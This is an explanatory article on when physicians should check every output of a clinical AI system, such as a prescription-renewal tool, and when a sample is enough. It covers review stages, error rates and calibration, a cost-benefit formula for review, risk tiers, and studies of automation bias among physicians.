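# Human review of clinical AI outputs: when every output should be checked, and when a sample is enough

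## What it means to review an AI output, and why review is staged

In human review of clinical AI, a qualified person checks what an AI system has produced, such as a reading of a scan, a draft message or a proposed treatment, and corrects any errors. For example, a hypothetical system might make 1,000 prescription-renewal decisions a month for a group of clinics. Patients who are running out of a long-term medicine answer questions online, and the system either approves each renewal or holds it for a physician. The clinics could have physicians check all 1,000 decisions, or only the doubtful ones and a sample of the rest. Many organisations start by checking everything and plan to check less once the system has proved reliable.

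Renewing a prescription is a bigger decision than refilling it, because a refill hands out supply that a prescriber has already authorised, while a renewal authorises more. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a contract covering a real renewal system, lists eight things to establish before a renewal: the exact drug and dose, the condition it treats, whether it still works, any side effects, interactions with other medicines, recent changes in health and overdue laboratory tests, allergies, and current symptoms. A mistake on any of them can make an approval harmful. Each approval is therefore a consequential output, meaning one that could change a patient's care for the worse if it is wrong and someone acts on it. Reviewing it requires, at a minimum, that the physician can see the material behind the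 decision, rather than a screen showing only the word "approve", and has the power to change the decision.

### One renewal, four stages

Suppose a 61-year-old man who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure asks for a 90-day refill. Three weeks ago his cardiologist halved the dose because he was getting dizzy when he stood up. He photographs an old bottle, the system misses the newer prescription, and it approves 90 days at the old dose. What happens next depends on how the clinics are using the system.

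They may be running it silently. The University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI*, a collaboration on standards for such trials, describes silent mode as a period in which a tool makes predictions about patients on live or near-live data without affecting their care. Under the definition in *The silent trial*, clinicians do not see the predictions either, so the predictions cannot influence them. The system logs "approve" for the man's request, and nobody acts on it. His physician handles the request as she always has, sees the cardiologist's note and prescribes the lower dose. The AI's error does not affect his care, and it is found when somebody compares the log with what physicians decided. However, a silent run tests only the system, and does not show what a busy physician would have done with "approve" already on her screen.

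In full pre-release review, a qualified human checks every output before it reaches the patient, the pharmacy or the record. The man's renewal waits in a queue until a physician opens it, notices the newer prescription and corrects the dose. If she misses the error, the pharmacist may still see two different strengths on file, and the man may notice the number on the label before he takes a tablet.

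Many writers call this arrangement "human in the loop". The term "asynchronous" is less dependable, because it is used for review both before and after an output takes effect. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a system that interviews the patient, after which a physician must authorise any advice before the patient sees it. The paper calls this "asynchronous oversight" because the interview and the advice happen separately. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, use "asynchronous" for oversight of a system that has already acted, which they call "human on the loop". A hospital that reads "asynchronous oversight" in a vendor's plan should ask which kind the vendor means.

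In full retrospective review, the physician still checks every output, but only after it has taken effect. The man's renewal goes straight to the pharmacy, so the pharmacist is the first person who could stop it and the man is the second. The physician may review it that evening or three days later. If she finds on the third day that the dose is wrong, she can cancel the prescription or, if he has already collected the tablets, telephone him so that he takes the wrong dose for three days instead of ninety. For a patient with a severe allergy to the drug, a call on the third day comes too late. Retrospective review can prevent only the harm that has not yet happened when the reviewer finds the error. Poursoltan and colleagues accordingly include, as one test of such arrangements, whether staff detect errors while they can still correct them.

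Once the clinics move to escalation and sampling, most approvals go out without a physician ever reading them. The system gives each approval a confidence score and escalates any that scores below a threshold, say 95%, to a physician before release. An approval can also be escalated by a rule, for instance when two records conflict, or because a patient or pharmacist asks for a human. In sampling review, physicians also check a chosen fraction of the remaining outputs, at random or by a stated rule, and usually after release. The man's photograph was sharp and the label legible, so the system scored his approval at 99% and no rule applied. With a random sample of 10%, there is a 90% chance that no physician sees his renewal, so he can count only on himself and his pharmacist to catch a mistake.

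A gate is the set of stated conditions that a system must meet before review moves to a less intensive stage. Utah's first prescribing pilot moves from pre-release review to retrospective review and then to random sampling. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) requires demonstrated safety in each stage before the pilot moves to the next.

### Counting the errors

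Applying a gate requires counting the system's mistakes. Suppose physicians establish the right answer for all 1,000 requests in one month. They find that 900 renewals should go through unchanged and 100 should not, for reasons such as a changed dose or an overdue blood test. In medical statistics, a "positive" result is one that signals a problem, so a positive here is a request that the system holds for a physician.

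| | System holds the request | System approves it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe to renew as it stands | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe to renew as it stands | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The ten unsafe requests that the system approved are false negatives, including the one for the man with the halved dose. The 45 safe requests it held are false positives. Those patients are not harmed by a wrong drug, but they wait, and a physician spends time on their requests for no benefit.

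Sensitivity is the share of unsafe requests that the system holds, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of safe requests that it approves, here 855 of 900, or 95%. Both are more useful than the overall share of correct decisions, which is 94.5%, because a system that approved every request would still be correct 90% of the time but have a sensitivity of zero. A physician who reviews approvals also needs to know what share of them are wrong, which is 10 in 865, or a little over 1%.

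All these figures come from a single month, and another month would bring different patients and slightly different counts. A confidence interval shows how far off the figures might be. Analysts calculate this range from the data using a method that, if the same exercise were repeated many times, would capture the true value in a stated share of the repetitions, by convention 95%. For the sensitivity of 90%, the 95% interval runs from about 83% to 94%, so the system might actually miss anywhere from six to seventeen unsafe requests in a hundred. The interval for specificity is narrower, about 93% to 96%, because specificity was calculated from 900 requests and sensitivity from only 100. Unsafe cases are generally rarer than safe ones, so the figure that matters most for patients is usually the least precise. The calculation also assumes that the physicians' answers are correct, but reviewers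 make mistakes too.

### Two things called calibration

People who plan these stages use the word "calibration" in two senses, and a system can succeed in one and fail in the other.

"Calibration" has two senses here. A calibration period is the first stretch of use, under full review, and its results determine whether the organisation may reduce review. Calibration is also a property of scores, which Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues explain in *Calibration* (2019) for models that predict disease: among patients to whom the model gives a risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 should have or develop the disease. Calibrated confidence applies the same idea to an AI system's confidence in its own outputs. Of the approvals that it scores at 90%, about 90% should be right.

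A system can pass its calibration period even if its confidence scores are badly calibrated. Suppose the clinics set a limit of 15 wrong approvals in 1,000 decisions, and the system makes ten. It gives 800 of its 865 approvals a confidence score of 99.9%, which implies about one wrong approval among them, but physicians find eight. It gives the other 65 a score of 97%, which implies about two wrong approvals, and physicians find two. The poor calibration matters once the clinics use the scores to decide which approvals physicians review. If physicians review only the approvals that score below 99%, the clinics will expect to miss about one error a month but will miss eight.

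Conversely, suppose a second system gives every approval a confidence score of 90%, and 90% of its approvals turn out to be right. Its confidence is calibrated, but it still fails the calibration period because one in ten of its approvals is wrong.

Scores that rank outputs well can still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish calibration from discrimination, which is a model's ability to give higher risks to patients who have the problem than to those who do not. If a system's confidence is too high across the board, its wrong approvals may still score lower than its correct ones. The clinics could then use the scores to choose which approvals to read first, but they could not take a score of 99% to mean a one-in-a-hundred chance of error.

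Checking whether confidence is calibrated also takes more data than the simple gate does. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve, which plots predicted against observed rates. In the renewal system the event is a wrong approval, which happens ten times a month, so the clinics would need 20 months of full review to collect 200.

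### Why full review comes first and seldom lasts

On the first day, nobody knows how often the system errs with these patients. The developer may have good figures from elsewhere, but as Van Calster and colleagues note, patients and rates of disease differ a great deal between centres, and a model that was accurate in one can mislead in another. When a physician reviews every output before release, the clinics can measure the error rate under working conditions, and the physician can still catch errors before they reach the patient.

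The law often requires a clinician to approve AI outputs. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) notes that only licensed prescribers can renew a prescription, and that Utah had to agree not to enforce its professional-conduct laws against the developer before the pilot could begin. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them.

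Full review also gives physicians and patients a reason to trust the system other than how convincing it sounds. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) argue in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* that nobody should grant a clinical system autonomy in advance. In their scheme, the system first only flags problems, then makes recommendations that humans review, and finally acts within narrow limits under continued supervision. Each move to the next stage depends on evidence and review results.

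The pressure to stop reviewing comes mostly from the time it takes. If a physician spends three minutes on each of the 1,000 decisions, review takes 50 hours a month. The clinics may have spent no more than that on renewals before they had the system, in which case it saves them no time. If each review takes 30 seconds, the monthly total falls to a little over eight hours, but it is hard to believe that anyone can go through eight separate checks in 30 seconds. Mello describes renewals requested by email as unpaid work on top of an already crushing administrative load, and Toro-Tobon points out more broadly that the clinicians expected to oversee AI already care for patients at the limits of their time and attention.

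Review also makes patients wait. A request that arrives on Friday evening may sit in the queue until Monday, and a patient who has run out of tablets misses doses in the meantime. For a routine renewal, the delay could do more harm than the error the physician is looking for.

A physician who reads the system's approvals in order encounters a wrong one about once in every 87. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians may grow less vigilant when a system rarely errs and so miss the few errors it does make, an effect psychologists call vigilance decrement. If the system improves to one wrong approval in 500, each hour of checking prevents less harm, and the physician has more reason to stop looking closely.

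Despite these pressures, less review is not the right goal everywhere. Poursoltan and colleagues say that the arrangements need not follow in sequence, and that for many applications a human decision before action may remain the right one in the long term. A single system may also need different levels of review for different outputs. The clinics could keep having a physician review every blood thinner renewal, but only a sample of the renewals for hay-fever tablets.

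## Which outputs need a human check

Whether a physician should check a given output depends on how much harm the check is likely to prevent and what it costs. A short formula puts the two together. The value of reviewing one output is

p·d·H − (1 − p)·f·K − c

where

- p is the chance that the output is wrong;
- d is the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects;
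- H is the harm that a correction averts;
- f is the chance that the reviewer overturns a correct output;
- K is the harm that follows when she does;
- c is the cost of the review, including the harm of any delay.

A review prevents harm only if the output is wrong (probability p) and the physician notices the error (probability d). If an uncorrected error causes harm H, the review prevents p·d·H on average. But the physician will sometimes change a correct output (probability f), and if that causes harm K, the review adds (1 − p)·f·K on average. The review does more good than harm if p·d·H is greater than (1 − p)·f·K.

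All the terms need the same unit. One unit is the burden of one routine review, which is about three minutes of a physician's time and a short wait for the patient. A harm of 50 units is one that the clinics would do 50 reviews to prevent, using two and a half hours of physician time.

Suppose one output in 100 is wrong, the physician catches 60% of the errors and never overturns a correct output, and the burden of each review is equivalent to 1 unit of harm. If an error does 50 units of harm, perhaps a few days of nausea, a review prevents 0.01 × 0.6 × 50 = 0.3 units on average, so it is not worth doing. If an error does 5,000 units of harm, perhaps a hospital admission, the same review prevents 30 units on average and is worth doing.

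When f is zero, a review breaks even at an error probability p of c/(d·H) and is worthwhile at any higher probability. This threshold is 3.3% for the 50-unit harm and 0.033%, or one in 3,000, for the 5,000-unit harm. A system that errs once in 200 outputs can therefore go unchecked in the first case, but its outputs need review in the second, where its error rate is 15 times the threshold.

Medicine has used this reasoning since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer described a threshold model for treatment. *The threshold model revisited* explains that treating and not treating have the same expected value at a certain probability of disease, and that a doctor should treat above it. The same model applies to review if "the patient has the disease" is replaced with "the output is wrong". *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule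 for software that reads financial documents, under which a person should check a field if its chance of being correct is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the chance that the field is still wrong after review, c is the cost of the review, and L is the loss from an error. Fields whose errors have different consequences therefore need different confidence thresholds.

Longer reviews also catch more errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI model that checked drafts written by AI. It counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking every line took 27 minutes, so it saved time on average only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. In tests on 25 faulty drafts at each level, one lookup caught 32% of the errors, three caught 48% and nine caught all of them. A single lookup would therefore save time on average once more than about 1.6% of drafts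 contained an error. If physicians' checks work the same way, a quick look for a recent dose change could be worth doing on renewals that do not justify going through all eight items.

### When the reviewer is the one who errs

When errors are rare, f should not be left at zero, because the physician sees about 99 correct outputs for every wrong one and has many chances to overturn a correct one. If a wrong overturn also does 5,000 units of harm, a physician who overturns 0.6% of correct outputs adds 29.7 units of harm per review. The review itself adds 1 more, for a total of 30.7. She prevents only 30, so the clinics would do slightly better without her.

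Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI models and human staff extracted quality measures from hospital records. In nearly half of the cases where they disagreed, the AI was correct and the human was wrong. A hospital that always took the human answer would have replaced many correct answers with wrong ones.

When f is above zero, the break-even probability becomes (c + f·K)/(d·H + f·K). If the physician overturns 2% of correct outputs, and H and K are both 50, the break-even probability rises from 3.3% to 6.5%. The clinics can keep K down by having her call the patient or the cardiologist before she cancels anything, since a needless call does much less harm than a needless cancellation.

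### What sets the harm

H depends most obviously on severity. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), experienced clinicians rated harmful next steps in 61 published cases on a World Health Organization scale that runs from no harm through mild, moderate and severe to death. Such a scale ranks harms but doesn't measure how much worse one is than another, which the formula requires. H is also an average over everything an error might lead to. If one wrong dose in 100 leads to a 5,000-unit hospital admission and the other 99 have no effect, H is 50.

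Reversibility also matters. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), which grades the clinical decisions of AI systems, counts a harm as mild if it is minor, transient or readily reversible. But reversibility can be hard to judge. In *Can You Undo It?* (2026), a study of AI agents outside medicine, one author checked a draft classification of 150 software tools by how far their actions could be undone. He agreed with the draft on 75 of the 148 he rated, and some of the disagreements were about who could carry out the recovery. He approved most of his ratings in batches that an AI had proposed, so the exact figure means little, but the question of who can undo an action also applies in medicine. For example, once a patient has collected his tablets, the clinic depends on him to stop taking them.

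Reviewing an output before release is more useful, compared with reviewing it afterwards, the sooner an error would cause harm. If a wrong dose would take three weeks to hurt anyone, catching it before release has almost no benefit over catching it on the third day. If the patient is severely allergic to a recommended drug, nearly all the benefit comes from checking before release, because the drug could harm the patient before a later review finds the error.

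Finally, someone later in the process may catch the error anyway. If a wrong renewal would otherwise do 5,000 units of harm but a pharmacist would stop half of them, H for the physician's review is 2,500, and the break-even probability doubles to 0.067%. Clinics should be careful about lowering H for this reason. A pharmacist using the same outdated medication list will tend to miss the same errors as the physician, and she may look less closely if she believes a physician has already checked. A patient can notice an unfamiliar tablet but usually not a missing blood test.

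### Three drugs

The table applies the formula to three kinds of renewal. The harm values are invented, and the other numbers are the same as before: 1% of outputs wrong, 60% of errors caught, 1 unit per review and no correct outputs overturned.

| Renewal | Harm of an error (H) | Break-even probability | Value of a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin D, ordinary dose | 20 | 8.3% | −0.88 |
| Levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone | 500 | 0.33% | +2 |
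| Antiarrhythmic, for an irregular heartbeat | 10,000 | 0.017% | +59 |

Even for a vitamin, H depends on more than the name of the drug. Some vitamin D capsules hold a week's dose or more, and renewing them as a daily tablet is a different sort of mistake from renewing an ordinary dose for a month too long. It may still be worth reviewing a few ordinary vitamin renewals when the formula gives a net loss, because the formula counts only the benefit to the patient concerned, and the clinics also learn from a review how often the system errs.

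It is harder to decide whether levothyroxine renewals need a human check. Too much of the drug can disturb the heart rhythm and thin the bones, but this usually takes weeks or longer, and a routine blood test shows the problem. For a healthy 35-year-old with a test booked next month, H may be far below 500. For an 80-year-old with heart disease and no test in two years, H is higher, and so is the chance that the dose is wrong. Utah's pilots use a list of permitted drugs, which cannot distinguish between these two patients. *Digital Nutrition Care Ecosystem* proposes a rule for dietary advice that could distinguish between them. Each task has a list of required information, and the system must ask for any missing item or decline to answer. Advice on restricting potassium, for example, requires recent laboratory values, kidney function and current medicines. Under the same rule, a levothyroxine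 renewal without a recent blood test would go to a physician.

The antiarrhythmic seems to need review at almost any error rate, since a wrong dose of some of these drugs can cause a fatal heart rhythm with little warning. But wrongly stopping the drug can be just as dangerous. If K is also 10,000, a reviewer who overturns 0.6% of correct renewals cancels out the benefit of review, so these renewals need a reviewer who knows the drug.

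### "Normal" scans and refused treatment

When an AI wrongly reads a scan as abnormal, the patient usually gets another test, and somebody will probably discover the mistake before treatment starts. After a wrong "normal" reading, the patient goes home and may get no follow-up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of "abnormal" readings are wrong and cause 20 units of harm each, while 0.2% of "normal" readings are wrong and cause 3,000 units each. If the radiologist catches 60% of the errors, reviewing a reading of either kind prevents 3.6 units of harm on average, even though the "abnormal" readings are 150 times as likely to be wrong.

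Reviewing only the "abnormal" scans, as many people would, leaves out the cases that the AI wrongly called normal. *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), a guide from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, describes software that filters out normal findings by itself and sends abnormal ones to a clinician. In a longer example, about a tool that looks for early signs of diabetes, the guide points out that the clinician never hears about patients who fall below the tool's threshold, and that some of them could come to harm much later. In *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, a field study of mouth cancer screening, experts who looked beyond the lesions that the AI had flagged found four high-risk ones that it had missed.

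A radiologist who reviews the "abnormal" scans may dismiss a true finding. If she dismisses 1% of the true findings, and each dismissal causes 3,000 units of harm, each review adds 21 units of harm on average and prevents 3.6. A clinic could reasonably require a second opinion before anyone downgrades an "abnormal" scan.

Refusals of treatment are easy to overlook because no drug is dispensed, so the patient has no label to question and no pharmacist is involved. The renewal system held 135 requests for a physician, 45 of which were safe to renew. If it had instead turned all 135 patients away and told them to book an appointment, some would not have booked and would have stopped taking a drug they need.

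About one refusal in three would be wrong, compared with about one approval in 87. If a wrong refusal does 50 units of harm, reviewing a refusal prevents 10 units on average. Reviewing an approval would prevent as much only if a wrong approval did more than 1,400 units of harm. When physicians don't have time to review every case, they should choose the cases where review is expected to prevent the most harm. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) derives this rule in a study of environmental AI. Here, that might well mean reviewing the refusals before most of the approvals.

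### The regulators' scheme

Most published schemes grade clinical AI only by its potential harm. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) sorts software into four categories by the seriousness of the patient's condition and the role of the software's output in the decision. Category IV has the highest impact.

| Condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
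|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration. A condition is serious if accurate diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid unnecessary interventions, or if timely action is important to prevent lasting harm. An output that treats or diagnoses leads to immediate or near-term action. One that drives management guides the next test or treatment, and one that informs management doesn't lead to any immediate or near-term action. Software that reads brain scans to choose a treatment for acute stroke is in category IV. Category I includes software that stores blood pressure readings for later.

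Some of the results are odd. Sound therapy for tinnitus (ringing in the ears) is in category III because it treats the condition, while a calculator that tells people with diabetes how much insulin to take before a meal is in category II because it only aids treatment. Too much insulin can kill within hours, and it is hard to see how a wrong sound could do as much harm.

The main problem with using the scheme to decide what to review is that it grades products, not individual outputs. Software used for several conditions takes the highest category that any of them would give it, so a renewal system that handles antiarrhythmics would have the same grade when it renews vitamins. The scheme also does not account for the error rate or later safeguards. The document lists the user's ability to detect a wrong output as a factor in safety, but only the two factors in the table determine the category.

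IMDRF's 2025 guide fills some of these gaps. It considers whether the user has enough time to review the basis for an output, how soon harm could follow, and whether the software creates a single point of failure, meaning that nothing else would stop its error from reaching the patient. It still suggests setting the probability of software failure to 1, because there is no broad agreement on how to estimate it. This is a sensible way to compare harms before a product is in use, but a hospital cannot use it to decide whether to stop reviewing, since a system that errs once in ten outputs is given the same probability as one that errs once in 10,000. Neither document is meant to answer that question, and the legal class of a device is a separate matter.

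### Tier proposals from 2025 and 2026

Newer proposals sort uses of AI into three or four tiers and ask for more human oversight as the potential harm rises. The usual reason, given in *Balancing Innovation and Control*, is that a human check on every output is not always practical or necessary. The proposals differ mainly in how they measure harm. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* sorts uses by how severe and direct the harm would be, and warns that errors in decision support can hurt patients even when a clinician signs off. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* sorts them by the consequences of an error and whether it can be reversed. It adds that the same output may be acceptable in one setting but not in another, which a fixed list of tools would miss. Its tiers are based on expert judgement because nobody had run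 prospective trials of these models in intensive care.

*From Algorithm to Bedside* rates uses of AI on a traffic-light scale. Drafts of messages to patients are yellow and always need human review. Autonomous prescribing is red, meaning it should be avoided without formal evidence and governance. A prescription renewal system would also be red once physicians stopped reading every approval. Poursoltan and colleagues are cautious too, and their example of a fully automated predictive system takes only predefined, low-risk actions.

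Hospitals have also begun to base their checks on risk. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How do hospitals define 'safe to deploy' for AI?*, Parkview Health in Indiana classes each tool as high, medium or low risk and rigorously validates those that influence diagnosis or treatment. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) have published joint guidance. According to a summary by the law firm Fenwick, *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, the guidance scales monitoring to the setting, the patients and how close a tool is to decisions about care.

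Tiers like these are a reasonable stand-in for H on the first day, when nobody has local figures. They become less adequate once a calibration period has produced an error rate, because a tool that errs in 5% of cases and one that errs in 0.05% can fall in the same tier. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* comes closer to what the clinics need, because it calls for task-by-task rules on which actions a system may take alone, which a clinician must confirm and which the system must escalate.

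### Whether harm fits on one scale

Some clinicians will object that a missed cancer, a week of dizziness and three minutes of a physician's time cannot be measured in the same unit. Experience with the threshold model partly supports this objection. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that the threshold for starting treatment varies with how individual clinicians and patients weigh risks and benefits, and that researchers have not agreed on the best way to set it despite several attempts. Two clinics could rate the harm of the same error at 200 units and at 2,000, and neither could prove the other wrong.

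A tier list also implies a judgement about how much harm each error does, even if no one writes the number down. Suppose that a clinic reviews every levothyroxine renewal and no vitamin renewals, that 1% of each are wrong, and that reviewers catch 60% of errors. A review is then worthwhile only if an error does more than 167 units of harm. The clinic has therefore judged that a wrong levothyroxine renewal does more harm than that and a wrong vitamin renewal does less. If it also leaves sleeping tablet renewals unreviewed, and 3% of them are wrong, it has judged that each of those errors does less than 56 units of harm. People might well dispute that figure if they saw it written down.

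Doctors make such trade-offs every day. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* observes that they may treat for malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* adds that a single cost function can include medical, monetary and psychosocial costs.

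This reply shows that people already weigh unlike harms against each other, but not that any particular figure is right, so the clinics should work with ranges. If everyone agrees that an error does between 500 and 5,000 units of harm, the clinics in the example should review, and they don't need to settle the exact number. If the estimates run from 50 to 500, the decision depends on which figure is used, so the disagreement is worth arguing about.

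Ranges do not resolve one part of the objection. A clinic that is short of physicians has a reason to set H low, because it pays for the reviews while patients suffer the errors. Patients, or at least someone who does not pay for the reviews, should have a say in setting H.

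## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

The examples so far assumed that a physician catches 60% of the system's errors. In the renewal system, ten of the 865 approvals each month are wrong, so full review stops six of them. If physicians catch only 30%, the clinics would lose only three corrections a month by ending full review. The case for keeping review therefore depends heavily on the detection rate, and the best evidence about that rate comes from studies in which someone independently established which outputs were wrong.

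### Measured detection rates

Biro and colleagues published an experiment in 2025 that closely resembles everyday review. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore-Washington area read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained factual inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions, and 35% to 45% of these faulty drafts went out unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, which puts the detection rate at 25% to 35%.

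More physicians left an error in place than left a draft untouched, so some of them must have reworded a faulty draft without fixing the error. A clinic that counted edits as a sign of careful review would have overestimated its reviewers. The physicians' own impressions were no more reliable, since 75% of them considered the drafts safe. However, the study was small and used simulated messages. With only four faulty drafts, the result also depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose.

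A larger experiment gives a similar figure, although its authors present the results mainly as a success. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. For each question, the physicians first recorded their own answer. They then saw an answer from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with its cited sources, and could change their answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

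The same data look worse as a test of how well physicians review AI answers. The paper's counts imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and that the physicians finished with the right answer in 31 of those, a detection rate of 34%. They also finished with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions in which the AI was right. Without review, 87.5% of the answers would have been correct, compared with 82.6% after review.

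This comparison is somewhat unfair to the physicians. In 61 of the 67 cases, they had started with a wrong answer and did not switch to the AI's, which might happen less often if they had not committed to an answer first. Exam questions also leave out the patient and the medical record, where a reviewer may find something the AI lacked. But *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises randomised trials from 2025 and 2026 that showed the same pattern. Physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, but not reliably better than the AI alone.

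Figures from working clinics are harder to find. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, studied a system that advised clinicians in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya in 2024. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records and judged that the system had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 of them. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* cites the study as finding that 67 of the 115 reached the final clinical documentation. The other 48, or 42%, did not, but that figure may overstate how often clinicians detected the errors. They left their documentation unchanged in 62% of all encounters, so they may have ignored some of the harmful advice along with much of the good advice.

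### Automation bias

Automation bias is part of the explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, defines it as a tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. Researchers first described it in aviation. In the renewal example, a physician who would have looked for the cardiologist's note on her own may not look for it once the screen shows "approve".

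Older studies show how large the effect can be and how much it varies. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment in which 27 radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience reduced the drop, but very experienced radiologists still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Clinicians did better in a study of electrocardiograms cited in *Black Box Warning*, where they accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of the cases.

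Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects physicians from wrong advice. They ran their randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group received the recommendations unaltered, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

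The group given faulty advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the group given unaltered advice scored 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three cases with faulty advice, physicians lost about 28 points on each of them. That is a large loss, especially since *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

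The trial did not measure how often physicians detected errors. The comparison group received correct advice, so a physician who spotted an error and ignored the recommendation would still have lacked the help that the other group had. Some of the 14-point difference may therefore reflect missing help rather than misplaced trust.

Showing reviewers the evidence behind an output can help them accept right answers, but it can also lead them to accept wrong ones. Chanda and colleagues found that when the AI was right, physicians who had started out wrong switched to the right answer in 77% of cases if they thought a cited source supported it, and in 34% if they did not. When the AI was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a citation supported it. The numbers are small,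 and the researchers did not assign citations at random, so the questions with convincing citations may also have been harder. Explanations did not clearly help in an earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%, and that adding explanations brought it to 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

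A warning about the particular case may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a traffic light and a score for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light averaged the judgements of three other language models, so the gain depends on those models noticing ChatGPT's errors. Those models would be less useful for a prescription renewal if they all read the same outdated medication list.

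Automation bias is also not inevitable. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, in which researchers checked whether physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments into their notes. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it. This is reasonable evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how the physicians would have responded to a wrong assessment.

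### When errors are rare and time is short

In most of the studies above, wrong outputs were far more common than in the renewal system, where about one approval in 87 is wrong.

| Setting | Share of AI outputs that were wrong | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Written cases, Pakistan | 50% | Scores 14 points lower than with unaltered advice |
| Messages to patients | 22% | Physicians dealt adequately with 25–35% of errors |
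| Dermatology questions | 12.5% | Physicians finished with the right answer in 34% of these cases |
| Kenyan clinics | 7.8% | 42% of harmful advice stayed out of the final record |
| Lung pathology | 2.3% | 10% of wrong predictions turned a right diagnosis into a wrong one |

The last row comes from *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases both with and without AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of these the pathologist adopted the error and was less accurate as a result. This is encouraging, but pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, because in some of those observations they may have been wrong without the AI too.

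The table can't show whether vigilance falls as errors become rarer, because its rows differ in task, reviewers and what the researchers counted. Testing this would require giving similar reviewers the same task at different error rates. There is still good reason to expect the vigilance decrement that AHRQ warns about. For the renewal system, reading 865 approvals at three minutes each takes 43 hours. A physician who catches 60% of the errors finds one for every seven hours of reading, and one who catches 30% finds one for every 14. Few people could stay attentive through two working days to find a single error. Staying attentive is easier for participants in an experiment, who know that someone is watching and may well guess that some of the outputs are wrong.

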